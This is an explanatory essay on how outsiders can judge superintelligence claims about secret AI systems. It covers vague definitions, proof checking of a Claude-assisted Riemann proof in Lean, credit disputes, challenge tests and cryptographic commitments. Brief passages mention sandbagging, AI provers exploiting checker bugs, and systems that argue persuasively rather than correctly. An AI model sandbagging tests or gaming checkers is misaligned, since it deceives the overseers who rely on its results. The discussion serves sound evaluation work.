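# Assessing claims of superintelligence when the system is secret or restricted

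## What a claim of superintelligence says, and why secrecy makes it hard to check

Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. For a long time, mainly philosophers and forecasters discussed the subject. By the autumn of 2026, company heads, members of Congress and the US president had all used the word in public, some of them about systems that already exist. Developers and governments keep some of the strongest systems' capabilities secret because disclosing them would be dangerous or would help a rival. An outsider may therefore have to judge whether a system is superintelligent without being able to run it.

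Scientists normally check extraordinary claims by independent replication, in which other people repeat the result with their own access and methods, without relying on the claimant. Secrecy makes this impossible or unsafe. Outsiders can still use weaker substitutes, such as checking a result the system produced, sending in auditors, running tests inside a sealed machine, relying on officials who have had a classified briefing, or watching what investors do. How much any of these methods can show depends on exactly what someone has claimed, and the word "superintelligence" alone is too vague to test.

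### One word, several thresholds

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes systems that are only slightly better than humans, and systems such as chess engines that beat every human at one task but can do nothing else. The definition doesn't specify how large the margin must be or how many domains count as "virtually all". Bostrom also allowed that a system might qualify through its speed, or as a large collective of lesser minds, as well as through the quality of its thinking, so someone claiming superintelligence could in principle mean ten thousand copies of a fairly ordinary system.

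Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence, and means a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as humans do. Neither concept has an agreed threshold, as NDTV noted when covering a dispute in November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk, who heads the developer SpaceXAI, declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on 22 November that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning cars that drive themselves anywhere, in any conditions, with no human ready to take over. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already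 carry paying customers.

Musk cited one extraordinary result in one field, and LeCun cited a gap in another. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in "virtually all domains", so neither example settles whether a system is superintelligent. Whether driving counts as a cognitive domain at all also depends on how the term is defined. LeCun still has the stronger argument, because anyone who claims superiority in nearly every domain has to show it in more than one.

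Others give different dates. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said at an NDTV event in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months off. In early December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote "As we approach superintelligence" (quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Some of these differences come from disagreement about the facts, but many must come from people using "superintelligence" to mean different things.

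Legislators have proposed an even lower threshold. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the two progressives proposed their bill on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers systems that equal or outdo people at cognitive work in many different fields, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system that does most desk work about as well as a competent professional would therefore be superintelligent and illegal under the bill. Such a system would usually be called AGI, and it falls well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A system would also qualify under the bill if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability no tester could try out in full.

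### The renaming order and the missing federal definition

President Trump made the word "superintelligence" even harder to use on 29 September 2026 by giving it a second meaning. He signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". MeriTalk, in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, quoted his reason: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the move as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

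The order's full text, printed in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, contains no capability threshold. Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal statute already defines as artificial intelligence. The statutory definition, given in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, covers any machine-based system that, for objectives humans define, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Both a spam filter and America.gov, the government's new portal for public services, meet that definition. America.gov runs on commercial chatbots, and the White House already uses the new term to describe it.

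A federal statement that an agency uses, tests or owns "super intelligence" therefore does not show how capable the system is. It may be a worse problem that the government would have no separate official term for a system that was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, if it ever had one.

The order also started a process that might have helped. It gave the president's science and technology assistant, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation for a federal definition and assess whether it should modify or replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline passed on 28 November 2026, and no draft seems to have been made public by 4 December. One may still exist, because the order leaves open whether anyone outside the White House will see the proposal, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The firm also noted that only Congress can change the statutory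 definition, so the equation with ordinary AI stands until Congress does so.

Even a published draft of the definition might give testers little to test against. The order ties the future definition to the capabilities in its opening section, where frontier systems "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". That passage doesn't specify a task, a score or a group of humans to beat. Yeni Şafak reported in *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* that the definition should reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier". The threshold would then move with the technology, so a system could qualify one year and not the next without having changed.

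### Turning the word into something testable

The solution is to replace the label with capability claims, which state that a system can do a specified thing, under specified conditions, with a specified reliability. If a developer announces that its secret model is "superhuman at finding software flaws", a doubter can start by asking which programs it was tested on, who chose them, and whether they were chosen before or after seeing the results. Turner remarked that some models already look superhuman in particular fields but still struggle with things people find straightforward, so a model's success on one task is weaker evidence that it can do similar tasks than a human expert's success would be.

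Reliability matters more than a selection of a system's best results suggests. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A published success may also leave out how many attempts it took, and so what it cost. If a system succeeds once in a hundred tries on average, 300 tries give it a 95% chance of at least one success, which the developer can then publish. This isn't necessarily cheating. When a program can easily recognise a correct answer, the extra runs only add to the cost of the result. But if an expert has to read all 300 answers to find the good one, the expert is supplying much of the ability.

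The detail that announcements most often leave vague is how much humans helped. The Riemann proof came from a mathematician working with Claude, which could mean anything from making a single request to spending months steering it and knowing which ideas to discard. The amount of help doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it greatly changes what the proof shows about Claude's ability.

The meaning of a superintelligence claim also depends on whom the system outperforms, which could be the median adult, the average professional, the best living specialist, or a team of specialists with a year and good software. Scores can also change a great deal with the harness, which is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and attempts, and with elicitation, which is the effort testers put into drawing out the system's best performance.

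Restated this way, the developer's claim might read as follows (the numbers are invented). The model is given the source code of 100 programs chosen by an outside panel and gets no human help after it starts. It finds an exploitable flaw in 80 of them, for under $5,000 each. The best of five professional teams, given a month, found one in 30 of them. If that claim were wrong, others could discover it. A claim of superintelligence summarizes many such statements across many fields, so it is fair to ask for a list of them.

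### "It can" and "it cannot"

One demonstration may be enough to show that a system can do something, provided that the answer was not in the training data, no human helped, and the output came from that system. Secrecy makes these conditions harder to confirm, but a demonstration that meets them may still be enough. A claimant who wants to prove a system's strength can choose a task that is safe to show.

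No finite set of tests can show that a system cannot do something, yet developers need to show this when they assure the public that a model cannot help build a weapon. If a system fails all of *n* independent trials, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that record at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 300 straight failures show only that the success rate is probably below 1%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would fail all 300 trials about a fifth of the time, but a determined user who made a thousand attempts would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

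The bound covers only the prompts, tools and effort that the testers used, and it assumes that the system was trying to do well. A model that deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, violates that assumption.

LeCun's argument has a related weakness when a system is secret. The absence of level-5 cars from the roads is decent evidence that the systems companies sell can't drive at that level. It is much weaker evidence about a system that a company or a government keeps to itself, which might have the ability without being used that way. Secrecy thus weakens the most natural rebuttal to a false claim of superintelligence, that nobody has seen the results such a system ought to produce.

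### Three obstacles

Evidence for a claim of superintelligence can be dangerous to publish. A working attack is the most convincing proof that a system can break a widely used code, but the details that would let other cryptographers confirm the attack would also let criminals use it. Something close to this may have happened at the start of December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, the National Security Agency, the US agency responsible for codes and signals intelligence, urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency's alarm is a sign that it took the disclosures seriously, but without the details of a working attack, the public still has to rely on testimony.

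Restricted access is a separate obstacle, even when the evidence is harmless. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement under which the government examines frontier models before their public release. Until release, only the developer, the government and the people they invite can run the model. Outsiders who later buy access may get a version that refuses the requests needed to test the claim, so their failure to reproduce the claimed result would be weak evidence against it.

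The evaluator may also be less capable than the system. A club chess player can see that an engine beat a grandmaster, because the rules decide the winner, but cannot say which of two quiet moves was better. Much of what people want from a superintelligent system, such as a research strategy or a policy forecast, would be similarly hard for a weaker evaluator to judge. This problem has already begun to appear. "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them," says Nat Purser, of an institute that campaigns for compulsory audits, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). More access would not solve the problem, because an evaluator with every file on the developer's servers could still fail to understand what the system was doing.

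These obstacles all hinder replication. Verification requires less, because it means checking by any means that a particular result or statement is correct, without necessarily producing it again. If someone claims to have found the two prime factors of an enormous number, anyone can check by multiplying them, without the machine or the method. But this check shows only that somebody found the factors. Replication would also show whether the system found them alone, at what cost and after how many failures. Most substitutes for replication verify one part of a claim, and the rest has to be taken on trust.

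### Who gains from saying too much or too little

When a claim has to be taken on trust, the claimant's motives matter. The most obvious reason for a company to overclaim is money. A critic quoted by the Associated Press called the race to superintelligence a "$10 trillion mission", and investors who believe in a prize of that size will pay a great deal for a share of the likely winner. Governments, like companies, may also overclaim for prestige. Trump's order opens with America "at the forefront" of a technological revolution. States have a further reason to overclaim if they want to deter rivals, because a rival who believes in a decisive cyber capability may hold back whether or not it exists. Nikita Khrushchev tried this in the late 1950s, when he boasted of far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union had.

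The law provides some check on these claims, because a listed company that misleads investors about what its product can do risks an enforcement case. That check could weaken. Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company disclosures, would soon make "super intelligence" a mandatory term, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court. If it took effect with the present federal definition, every listed company with a customer-service chatbot would have to use the term, and investors could no longer tell whether a company was boasting about its product or just following the rule.

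Developers' reasons to understate what their systems can do have grown quickly. Under the bill that Sanders and Casar proposed, people who violate the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, so a developer who announced superintelligence would be confessing to a crime. Milder bills also give developers reasons to understate capabilities. Three that Hashim and colleagues compared would set up a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and one would let the government limit how fast capabilities may grow. None of these bills is law, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having an apparent mandate to address AI policy. Any rule that takes effect at a capability threshold gives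 developers a reason to get test results just below it, or not to test at all.

Secrecy can also preserve a lead. Competitors who learn that something is possible know where to spend their money, even if they learn nothing about the method. An intelligence service with a system that finds unknown software flaws has even more reason to keep quiet, because a public demonstration would prompt its targets to fix those flaws.

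The same firm can face both pressures within a fortnight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the Nasdaq exchange for the company's share offering on 19 November 2026, the day before the Riemann announcement. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, published by Common Dreams, reported that on 30 November he proposed laws that would let the government block unsafe models and might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Courts tend to give extra weight to a statement that hurts the person who makes it. A call for rules on one's own company looks like such a statement, but these rules would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and proposing them implies that Anthropic's models are powerful enough to need restraint, which is not bad news for shareholders.

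## Checking published results when the system stays secret

A developer can support a claim about a secret system without giving anyone access to it, by publishing something the system produced and inviting outsiders to check it. This works best for problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. In November 2026, it gave mathematicians strong grounds to believe a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody had read the whole proof and the public couldn't use the model. It gave them much weaker grounds for judging the model's capability.

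### Finding an answer and checking it

Most people factoring 8,051 by hand would divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and the other primes in turn, and would succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, needs one multiplication to confirm it. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the schoolbook method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. Recovering the two primes from their product is so hard that much of the encryption on the internet depends on nobody being able to do it.

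The same gap appears in problems unrelated to primes. Numerama's *Résoudre ces problèmes de maths peut vous rendre millionnaire* retells an example from the Clay Mathematics Institute, the US foundation that offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. A university has 400 students, housing for 100 of them, and a list of pairs who may not both get a place. A clerk can check a proposed list of 100 students by going through its 4,950 pairs. But the number of possible lists has 97 digits, and nobody knows a method that finds a valid one quickly in every case or has proved that no such method exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, another of Clay's seven problems.

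These checks don't depend on where the answer came from. The product of 83 and 97 is 8,051 whether the factors came from a superintelligent machine, someone else's notes or a lucky guess. A weak checker can therefore be certain about an answer from a system it has never seen and couldn't understand.

Mathematical proofs should also work like this, since a patient reader can follow them in small steps. But referees have limited time, and an author's reputation affects how much of it they spend. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a five-page paper that relied on another, unpublished one. Specialists took him seriously because of his reputation. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* then quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that the proof as written was "incorrect, or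 at best far from complete".

Readers don't have to rely on the author's reputation to know that the steps of a formal proof are valid. The author writes every step in a language that a computer can parse, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one by fixed logical rules. Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the 2026 proof, used a language called Lean. Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

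### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes one complex number and returns another. The function returns zero at every negative even number. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane, where the real part is one-half. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given point strays from the standard estimate. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that trillions of them lie on the line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. There are infinitely many, so testing them one at a time could never prove the hypothesis.

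Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reported that he started work in earnest on 6 October, tried several approaches, found the crucial combination of methods on 15 November, and reached a more general version of the result the next day. He used an unreleased internal version of Claude, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that he didn't identify the version in his announcement.

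He posted a four-page note and a Lean archive of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, but no written proof that a mathematician could read through. He said a machine-generated written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. That figure may be unreliable, since IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it.

Within a day, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its mathematics library, endorsed the proof in a joint statement on 21 November. They said they had "full confidence" in it and certified both the proof and the statement of the theorem, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

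By comparison, when Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked a similar community to check one of his proofs in 2020, he waited about half a year for an answer, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. People had to translate his argument into Lean by hand, which can take days or weeks for a single textbook page. Alpöge's proof was already in Lean, so the checkers could skip this step, the slowest part.

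### How the checkers went about it

Anyone can produce a file that Lean accepts but that proves nothing interesting. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore lists conditions that a claimed proof must meet, the first being that the code compiles on someone else's machine. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error and published a log of his checks. Dozens of other people also recompiled the proof successfully, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

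The hardest condition to check automatically is that the formal statement matches the real conjecture. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement its author wrote. A careless or dishonest author could write an easy statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove that. Lean's syntax is flexible enough that an author could even redefine the whole numbers and then prove something that only looks like a famous theorem.

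The best protection is a statement that someone else wrote earlier for another purpose, and one existed in this case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, and the library's maintainers had checked that it was a correct translation. The American Institute of Mathematics used that statement in a list of open problems, with the proof left blank. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Sutherland also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis would follow from the theorem.

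The next danger is that a proof contains a hidden assumption. Lean allows an author to declare any statement an axiom, even a false one, and to skip a proof by typing "sorry". An author could use either to assume the conclusion somewhere in 17 million lines, where no human reader would find it. But Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, wherever it appears in the files. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms: the first treats statements that imply each other as equal, the second is the axiom of choice, and the third governs the construction of new objects by treating related objects as the same. Sutherland found that the archive's five main theorems used these three and no others.

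Lean itself could also be wrong. Its kernel has had bugs, and a bug matters more when an AI system writes the proof. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a valid argument, even if nobody intends to cheat. So the verifiers ran separately written checkers. Nanoda, written in the language Rust, accepted the whole exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean accepted every file, although five needed a second run with a higher limit on the number of computing steps. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

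Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so a source file can contain code that runs on the checker's machine. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in such a project "can spoil verification, destroy files, etc." As a further precaution, the independent checkers therefore worked on an export that contained only a plain record of the logical steps, with nothing to execute. The same precaution would be sensible for any large archive from a powerful AI system, whatever its author's intentions.

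*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few extra checks, including a pass over the complete export by Lean's official kernel, were still running when Sutherland updated his log on 22 November. None of the finished checks had found an error. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is slightly too strong, because an error in Mathlib's definition would also make the proof wrong, though the maintainers and everyone since would have to have missed it. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, put his confidence at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their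 hardest problems*. People seldom get such good evidence about the output of a system they can't examine.

The Clay Institute has moved more slowly. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. It has since moved the hypothesis to a list of "Active problems", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, although that summary confuses Alpöge with Atiyah. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its board can relax the publication requirement on expert advice. Its president, Martin Bridson, has called the announcement historic, but said of the prize that "we haven't decided", as The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports. He pointed out that the rules date from before AI could do this. The delay is poor evidence of a flaw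 in the proof, because Clay would have to wait for years even if all mathematicians were convinced.

### What a correct proof leaves open

A correct proof does not show how much of the work the human did. Alpöge is a Princeton PhD who won a prize for America's top young researcher in mathematics and had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. He says he chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps. Hindustan Times reports that he warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", because he isn't yet an expert in those parts.

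The division of credit therefore rests largely on the account of one mathematician, who doesn't fully understand what the system contributed. He is candid and gives away credit that most mathematicians would badly want, but he also works for the company whose product he is praising. Anthropic declined to comment and didn't make him available for interview, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Outsiders can't rerun the work with a less gifted mathematician, which would be the obvious way to find out how much he mattered.

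Developers can disclose more than this, and Anthropic did so for a smaller result in August. Claude had improved a long-standing result about the zeta function's zeros after failing to prove the full hypothesis. The paper, which lists Claude (2026) as its author, records that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and it includes an appendix on how the discovery happened. Anthropic's longer account has a section on what the coordinator of the work did and did not supply. Such a record still comes from the developer, but it gives an auditor specific statements to compare with the logs. A similar record for the November proof would help someone judging Claude's ability more than another checker would.

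Alpöge's timeline mentions approaches that he tried and dropped, but the evidence also leaves out how many other famous problems Anthropic's staff and models attacked that autumn without success. Solving one problem out of two attempted would be more impressive than solving one out of five hundred, although a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a major result in either case. There also seems to be no public estimate of how much the computing for this proof cost.

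Any claim of superintelligence also depends on a comparison with humans. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said on the day of the announcement that "I don't think any human was about to find this", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Hours later, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that an Italian mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had worked on it for nearly 12 years, and mathematicians are still reading it. Their verdict will not affect the certificate for Alpöge's proof, but it will affect the comparison with humans. If Masullo's draft holds up, one person will have proved the same theorem alone, and the evidence for superhuman ability will mainly be speed, about six weeks against nearly 12 years. If it fails, Conrey's judgement will look much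 stronger.

It would also help to know whether the proof contains a new idea or a vast combination of old ones, but nobody can say yet. Alpöge himself wrote that the code "is full of garbage" and that he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. The Chicago number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it have become "two quite different things". This deprives anyone assessing the system of useful information, because mathematicians used to learn how good an argument was while checking it.

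### Correct results, doubtful credit

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim has almost the opposite strengths. On 8 September 2026 the company announced that an unreleased model had solved Clay's problem about the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent, while a few mathematicians coordinated the process without contributing as experts. He gives the cost as at least $10 million, and Business Today, citing the Guardian, gives $15 million. The public therefore has figures for effort and cost and a clear statement about human help, which are missing or vague in the Riemann case.

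Outsiders are less sure that the result is sound and that the credit is fair. By late November the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, drawing on the BBC, reports that they received it more sceptically than the Riemann proof, partly because of allegations that OpenAI had relied on other researchers' earlier work more than it acknowledged. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results on the same day as OpenAI. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". If the agents did start from other people's ideas, the claim that they needed almost no human expertise would be much weaker, even if the theorem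 is true.

Alpöge and Buckmaster then claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, in a 79-page paper released on the same day as the Riemann proof. It concerns fluids with no outside force acting on them, whereas the September results had included one. According to the paper's repository, a numerical certificate on which the proof depends was still unreleased, and nobody outside the team had checked the claim in the days after the announcement. Alpöge's talent and honesty were the same for both claims, but outsiders soon had good reason to believe the Riemann proof and not yet the Navier–Stokes result, because of what he had given them to check.

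OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, consisted of 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Understanding AI counts 706 of them as significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Even those with Lean proofs need some human checking, because Mathlib contains ready-made statements of only some famous problems. For other problems, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The hundreds of manuscripts without Lean proofs need referees, all at the same time. A release this large reduces the worry about a single lucky success, but readers would still want to know how many problems the model tried.

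A year earlier, OpenAI staff had made a claim that failed even though the mathematics was sound. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The Decoder reports that the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. A proof checker wouldn't have caught it, because a correct solution passes whether it is new or copied from a journal. GPT-5 did show a useful ability to search scattered literature, but that is a different capability from the one Weil had announced.

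A dispute in biology raises the same question. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026). Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work as described, but not who had the idea. Dated records of what people typed into the model and what it replied would be much better evidence of that, but outsiders would need permission to see them.

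These disputes suggest that a developer should publish at least the prompts, the human interventions, the material the model had access to, the number of attempts, and the cost alongside a checked result. The developer could do this while keeping the model's weights and training methods secret. Outsiders would have to trust the records or send someone to inspect them.

### Where answers can be checked, and where they can't

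Commentators disagree about what the Riemann proof implies for AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI's dangers for decades, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI considers that possibility, but also the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model that solves the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

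Strong results in mathematics may not generalise to other fields, because developers can train a model against an automatic checker millions of times and discard every wrong answer before anyone sees it. AI is therefore likely to be unusually strong in the fields where outsiders can best verify a secret system's results. A developer could publish flawless evidence from those fields even if its system were mediocre in others.

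Some fields outside pure mathematics allow nearly the same kind of checking. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate working cryptographic software into Lean, state what the software is supposed to do, and have AI systems write proofs that it does so. Lean's kernel checks every proof and rejects invalid ones. People still have to trust that the translation is faithful and that the specification describes the right behavior, which is the matching problem from the Riemann case. A computer can also check schedules, routes and game-playing against their rules. An attack on a computer system can be checked by seeing whether it gets in, although publishing a working attack may be too dangerous.

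Checking is slower and less certain in laboratory science. A chemist can make a proposed material and measure it, and a biologist can test an enzyme, but a medical treatment may need years of trials to show whether it helps patients. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent of Lean that can certify an answer nobody can explain. Outsiders can still verify such results one at a time, at considerable expense, but a system that produced ideas faster than laboratories could test them would leave most of its claims unchecked.

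Forecasting can supply a record of success, but only over many questions. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another of Clay's problems would be solved before the end of 2026. The Riemann proof doesn't show that their estimate was wrong, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. A secret system could show that it beat the best human forecasters if it published hundreds of dated forecasts. This would work for questions that resolve within months, but would take decades for questions about the 2050s.

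Advice on strategy, policy and long-run research programmes is the hardest to check. Suppose a system advises a government to abandon one energy technology and spend the money on another. The results arrive after 15 years and depend on wars, elections and prices as well as on the advice, and nobody can observe what the other choice would have produced. Until the results arrive, a checker less capable than the system has only its arguments to judge, and the system could be much better at making an argument persuasive than at making it right.

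## Proving a capability without revealing the method

A developer that publishes results chooses which ones outsiders see. In a challenge test, the doubter sets the problems instead, and the claimant returns the answers without explaining how it found them. Italian mathematicians once won reputations and jobs in such contests. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fiore and Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher in Venice, each set the other 30 problems. Fiore's teacher had taught him to solve cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q, which almost nobody else could do, and all 30 of his problems required this. Tartaglia solved them within two hours, while Fiore did badly on Tartaglia's more varied problems. Tartaglia's answers showed that he had a method, which he kept secret for another four years.

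### Problems that the doubter makes

Someone who can't solve cubic equations can still set one by starting from the answer. A doubter who picks x = 7 and the expression x³ + 6x can work out that it equals 343 + 42, then pose the problem x³ + 6x = 385. This one is too easy, because anyone who tries the whole numbers in order from 1 will find the answer on the seventh guess. A good test needs so many possible answers that guessing is hopeless.

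Codebreaking is one source of such problems. Suppose a developer says that its secret model can break a widely used cipher, which scrambles text with a secret key. A doubter makes a key from 128 random ones and zeros, scrambles a page of text with it, and sends the developer both versions of the page. The developer must then send back the key. A random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to try them all. A single correct key therefore rules out luck, and the test endangers nobody because the key protects only the test page.

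Showing that the method is reliable takes more keys. At 95% confidence, ten straight successes show a success rate of at least 74%, and 59 straight successes are needed to show a rate of at least 95%. The calculation is the same as for a run of failures.

Luck is the easiest explanation to exclude. The developer might also have stolen the key, which is a serious possibility if the system is good at hacking, because copying a file from the doubter's laptop is much easier than breaking a cipher. The doubter should therefore make the key on a computer that has never been online. The key must also be truly random. If a program derives it from the time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possible keys, and a laptop can try them all almost instantly.

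Ordinary computing power can explain a success when the problem is too small. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recovered a 56-bit key in under three days, using no new mathematics and a machine that cost less than $250,000. A doubter should test the claim against the full-strength cipher and work out what the best published attack on it would cost.

Hidden human help is harder to exclude. The developer might employ excellent cryptographers or pass the problem to an intelligence agency. The doubter can send a thousand problems at an unannounced hour and demand answers within minutes, which leaves people no time to work on each one. But people could have written an ordinary program beforehand to solve them. A challenge test therefore shows that somebody on the claimant's side has the ability, but a sealed test is needed to show that the answers came from a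 particular model.

Some challenges also expose the method. A doubter could put a secret file on a well-defended server, ask the developer to read it, and record the network traffic. If the attack succeeds, the recording contains it. Even in the codebreaking test, the time each answer takes may reveal something about how the method works.

### Dated secrets

A claimant who already has a result may want to keep it secret now and prove later that they had it. In 1610 Galileo sent out a scrambled sentence about Saturn to secure his priority. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a statement about two moons of Mars. Anagrams are weak proof because the same letters can spell several discoveries.

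A modern commitment removes that ambiguity. The claimant takes the secret text *m*, adds a random number *r*, and publishes c = H(r, m). H is a hash function, such as SHA-3, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-3 code, so the text stays secret. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code either, so the claimant can't swap the text afterwards. To open the commitment, the claimant publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the code.

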